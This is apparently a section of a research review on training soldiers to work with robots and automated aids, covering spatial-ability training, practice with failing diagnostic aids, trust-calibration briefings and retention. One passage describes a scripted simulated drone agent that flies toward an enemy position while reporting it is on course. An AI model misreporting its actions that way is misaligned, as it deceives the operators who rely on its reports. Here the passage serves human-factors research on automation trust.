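An army that has to accept nearly everyone can still train them. Training might improve a weak ability, such as picturing a scene from the robot's position, or teach soldiers how a particular robot fails. Knowing a robot's faults is useful only until those faults change, while better spatial ability would help with any robot if the improvement lasts and carries over to the job.

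### Raising the ability itself

Spatial ability can improve quickly. Schuster and colleagues cite a study in which people became better at picturing objects in space after just watching the view from a camera that circled a building. They also cite Green and Bavelier, who found in 2003 that gamers were better than other people at attending to objects spread across a scene. In a follow-up study, ten days of video-game training produced the same improvement. This is better evidence that playing causes it, since the first result could just mean that attentive people like games.

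The finding is encouraging because a gunner looking for enemies on all sides of a tank also has to attend to a whole scene. But the improvement has to transfer from the game to the gunner's job. Psychologists disagree about how much transfer to expect, and meta-analyses have reached conflicting conclusions. Schuster and colleagues gave their 120 students no game training, so their study doesn't show whether ten days of games would help a robot operator plan better routes.

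Among the ground robot operators in that study, spatial ability was related to route success at .46 when gaming was held constant. If that relation is entirely causal and training raises spatial ability by half a standard deviation, route success should rise by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (.46 × 0.5). An army would gain about as much by accepting only the top half of applicants on a test that correlated .30 with performance. If half of the improvement in spatial scores only reflects familiarity with the test, the gain in route success falls to about 0.12 standard deviations.

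The closest evidence from robot operators comes from the University of Central Florida. Barnes and colleagues report that researchers there briefly taught operators how the view from a ground robot's camera relates to the view from a drone's. The operators did better at the robot task and improved on standard spatial tests. Barnes and colleagues give no figures for the gains and don't say who the operators were.

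The course may have improved performance on the robot task without raising spatial ability, because matching the two views was part of the task. Test scores also tend to rise when people take a test a second time. The distinction may not matter much to an army that wants better operators. Barnes and colleagues mention that agencies using unmanned vehicles had already learned from experience that they needed to add lessons on what each camera shows. Teaching those views directly is safer than teaching a general skill and hoping it transfers.

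None of this work measured whether people with improved spatial ability use a machine's advice differently.

### Practicing with a machine that fails

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on the other kind of training, in which students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Because the computer recorded the clicks, the researchers could compare what each student checked with what they should have checked. That comparison measures complacency much more directly than anything in the ARL experiments.

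Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and kept the results of 23. All of them attended a four-hour session that included practice in finding faults by hand, and the experimenters warned them that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenters told them how many faults they had detected themselves. The other half practiced with an aid that made no mistakes.

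In the test that followed, the students worked for 100 minutes and 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
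| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students check more and catch the first missed fault far more often. The percentages correspond to eight of ten students who practiced and two of eleven who received only the warning, which leaves out two people. Even if both had been in the warning-only group and caught the fault, the difference would still be significant (one-tailed p = .03 instead of .007).

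The groups were almost equal by the second missed fault, apparently because the students who had received only a warning had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice therefore prevented one mistake, but that may matter on a real mission, where the first mistake could be missing an enemy.

Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed some trainees to wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had received only a warning. But they did no extra checking while the aid reported no fault, so the practice left them just as complacent about missed alarms.

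The two experiments fit the distinction between reliance and compliance. People who experienced missed alarms during training learned to take precautions when the aid was silent, and those who experienced wrong diagnoses learned to question its advice. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover each function of a machine and the ways it can fail. A gunner who trained only with a miss-prone aid would probably learn to keep searching between alerts but might still fire on a false alert.

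A single early failure can also affect later behavior. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same kind of simulation with 88 engineering students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Later, after either five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted this later wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). One more error in the early-failure group would have made the difference statistically non-significant.

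After that early failure, the students' stated trust dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed high throughout. They opened 97.4% of the information they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. A researcher with only a trust questionnaire might have concluded that the lesson was wearing off. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs about AI, warns of the opposite problem, that people may report a changed belief and still use the machine as before.

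People can check information without noticing what it shows. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, but four of these five seemed not to have taken it in. Training would have to teach such people to compare the readings with the diagnosis, because they were already opening the right ones.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. The Berlin results are compatible with this, because the practice there was more than simple practice. It included failures of the aid, and it made some errors less common without preventing them.

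The review also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Chen and Barnes thought that people with low attentional control do worse with a miss-prone agent because they run out of attention. If so, practice with failures could teach them to check more without giving them the time to do it. The trained students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment made nearly five more checks per minute than the others. An overloaded operator may have to neglect another task to make that many extra checks, while one with attention to spare would not, so the training might widen the gap between them.

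### Being told about a machine's limits

Practice with failures takes time and a simulator, but a general warning did not work as well in Bahner and colleagues' study. All of the students received the warning, and most of those who received nothing else overlooked the first missed alarm. A briefing with more specific information can have more influence, as it did when Dzindolet and colleagues told students why an aid might err.

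In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) combined a briefing with a practice mission. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. The participants worked in pairs to photograph ground targets with a simulated drone over five 40-minute missions. They believed a computer agent was flying the drone, but the pilot was a member of the research team following a script. The pilot sometimes misunderstood messages, and in the last mission flew the drone towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

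Ten pairs received training meant to calibrate their trust. They read on slides that the agent was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During practice the agent was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. Another ten pairs received ordinary training.

After the last mission, pairs given calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than pairs given ordinary training (p = .002). The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. Calibration training also did not significantly improve performance.

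Johnson and colleagues interpreted the higher rating as a sign of calibrated trust. But the agent failed in the same ways for everyone, so higher trust was better calibrated only if the other pairs trusted it too little. The training was also meant to work by lowering expectations at the start, yet the difference they report appeared only after the fifth mission. The slides may simply have made failures seem normal.

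In a third group of ten pairs, the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 during practice, to get the pairs into the habit of sharing it early. These pairs later overcame more of the agent's failures than those with ordinary training, and they photographed targets faster. Johnson and colleagues had designed this training to improve communication and expected it to help with equipment failures rather than the agent's. Training may therefore help operators work better with an unreliable agent without first changing how much they trust it.

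More recent trials with AI suggest that feedback matters. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 UK adults judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Some learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. This brought their ratings of individual cases closer to the AI's actual performance, but not their overall trust in the AI. Nobody's calibration improved steadily over the 15 cases.

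That lack of learning is unsurprising, because participants saw the AI's score, a reliability rating and a map of the areas that had influenced it, but did not find out which of its answers were correct. The study also measured only what people said about the AI, so it does not show whether those who knew about its limits would have followed it less often when it was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people who received feedback with people who did not. In one experiment, participants started out very confident of their own answers, but without feedback an AI still changed their minds 44% of the time in the final trials. When feedback showed that the AI was consistently unhelpful, the figure was 21%, which was not significantly above chance. In other experiments, where participants were unsure of their own answers, the figures were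 89% without feedback and 61% with it, so unsure people often kept following the AI even after feedback showed that it was unhelpful.

This suggests that robot operators learn little about an agent's faults from an hour of working with it unless someone tells them the right answers. A trainee who accepts a bad route and never learns it was bad may end up trusting the agent more.

### Does the gap between people close?

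All these studies test whether training helps on average. To make up for a difference between people, training has to help those who start behind more than those who start ahead. The following are invented scores for two courses in spotting a robot agent's mistakes.

| Invented scores out of 100 | Before | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High spatial ability | 70 | 80 | 80 |
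| Low spatial ability | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Gap | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Course A is useful because everyone improves by ten points, and if 60 is good enough for the job, everyone can now do it. But it does not compensate for low spatial ability, since the gap is as wide as before. Course B does compensate for it, because people with low spatial ability gain 25 points while the others gain ten.

The figures for AI advice look more like course A. Without feedback, people who were unsure of their answers changed their minds 45 percentage points more often than confident people. With feedback, the gap was still 40 points, although both groups followed the AI less. The comparison is rough because the figures come from three separate experiments and confidence in one answer is not a stable trait.

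A proper test needs people of high and low spatial ability, with half of each group receiving the training and half not. Researchers would then look for an interaction, meaning that the benefit of training depends on ability. The untrained people are necessary because those who start behind might catch up just by getting used to the controls. The task also has to be hard enough that people with high spatial ability don't reach the maximum score. Otherwise, their scores could not show the full benefit of training, and the gap might seem to close when it had not.

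Such a test needs many participants. Researchers need about 126 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of half a standard deviation. They need about 500 to have the same chance of detecting that one half of the sample benefits by half a standard deviation more than the other half. An experiment with 88 students, like Reichenbach and colleagues', would detect that difference only about one time in five.

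Gagnon's 1985 experiment on video games and spatial ability, which Schuster and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing this. Among people who started with little gaming experience, those who received game training improved more than those who did not. To show that the training compensated for inexperience, Gagnon would also need to show that experienced players benefited less. The experiment also measured scores on spatial tests and did not involve robots.

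No study of robot operators seems to have fully tested whether people who differ in spatial ability, attentional control or propensity to trust benefit from different courses. Tailored training is worthwhile only if they do. Barnes and colleagues argued in 2008 that the Army should tailor training to individuals, but their evidence was that people performed differently with the same aids. Reliable cues did help students with low spatial ability catch up, but the cues did part of the work for them, which is different from training.

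Training that prevents almost all errors can limit how much error rates differ between people with different traits, even if a study didn't test whether the training worked better for some of them. Of the 44 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study who had met an early failure, two accepted the later wrong diagnosis. If the researchers had divided those students into equal halves by any trait, the error rates of the two halves could have differed by at most nine percentage points. Among the 44 students without that experience, nine made the error, so the same split could have produced a difference of up to 41 points. We don't know whether any trait was related to those nine errors.

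Ventura and colleagues measured propensity to trust in all 418 people before introducing the AI, and their data are public. Anyone could use them to check whether knowing the AI's limits reduced the influence of propensity on trust. With about 84 people in each of the five groups, however, only a large change would be detectable. The correlation between propensity and trust would have to be about .35 lower in the group that learned the limits than in the other four combined.

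### Time, forgetting and software updates

Practice with failures is slow because people can check a machine's advice only if they know how to do the job themselves. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had a four-hour session without the aid, then practiced with it for an hour. If the Army's drone instructors spent five hours on each of their roughly 30 kinds of drones, it would take about 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of a 15-week course. Johnson and colleagues' training took only 70 minutes, but its calibration version did not improve performance.

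The experiments also provide little evidence about how well people retain the training. Bahner and colleagues tested their students in the same session as the practice with failures, and Johnson and colleagues completed their whole experiment in about seven hours. A soldier might not use a particular robot until months after the course. Webb and Hunt recommend teaching teams before a mission where a robot may fail, but they don't say whether hours, days or weeks beforehand would be best.

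Ordinary use may not refresh the lesson if the robot is reliable. An operator who receives ten suggestions a week from an agent that is wrong once in 200 will see a mistake about every 20 weeks. Instructors could add mistakes to exercises, but they would need to tell operators how rare mistakes are in normal use. Bahner and colleagues' aid missed one fault in five during practice. Someone who expected the same of a robot that misses one in a hundred would waste time checking it, and someone inclined to all-or-none thinking might stop using it.

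Software updates create a harder problem because the lessons are so specific. An operator who learned early that a robot misses obstacles may keep doubting it after engineers fix the fault. *The Belief Update Gate* lists this kind of anchoring on early feedback as one possible reason people stop revising their beliefs about an AI. The same update might also make the robot's route suggestions worse. Operators trained on the old version would then keep looking for obstacles the robot no longer misses while accepting its bad routes, much as the students who had practiced with missed alarms accepted the wrong diagnosis. Instructors would have to identify the new mistakes and then give operators practice with them.
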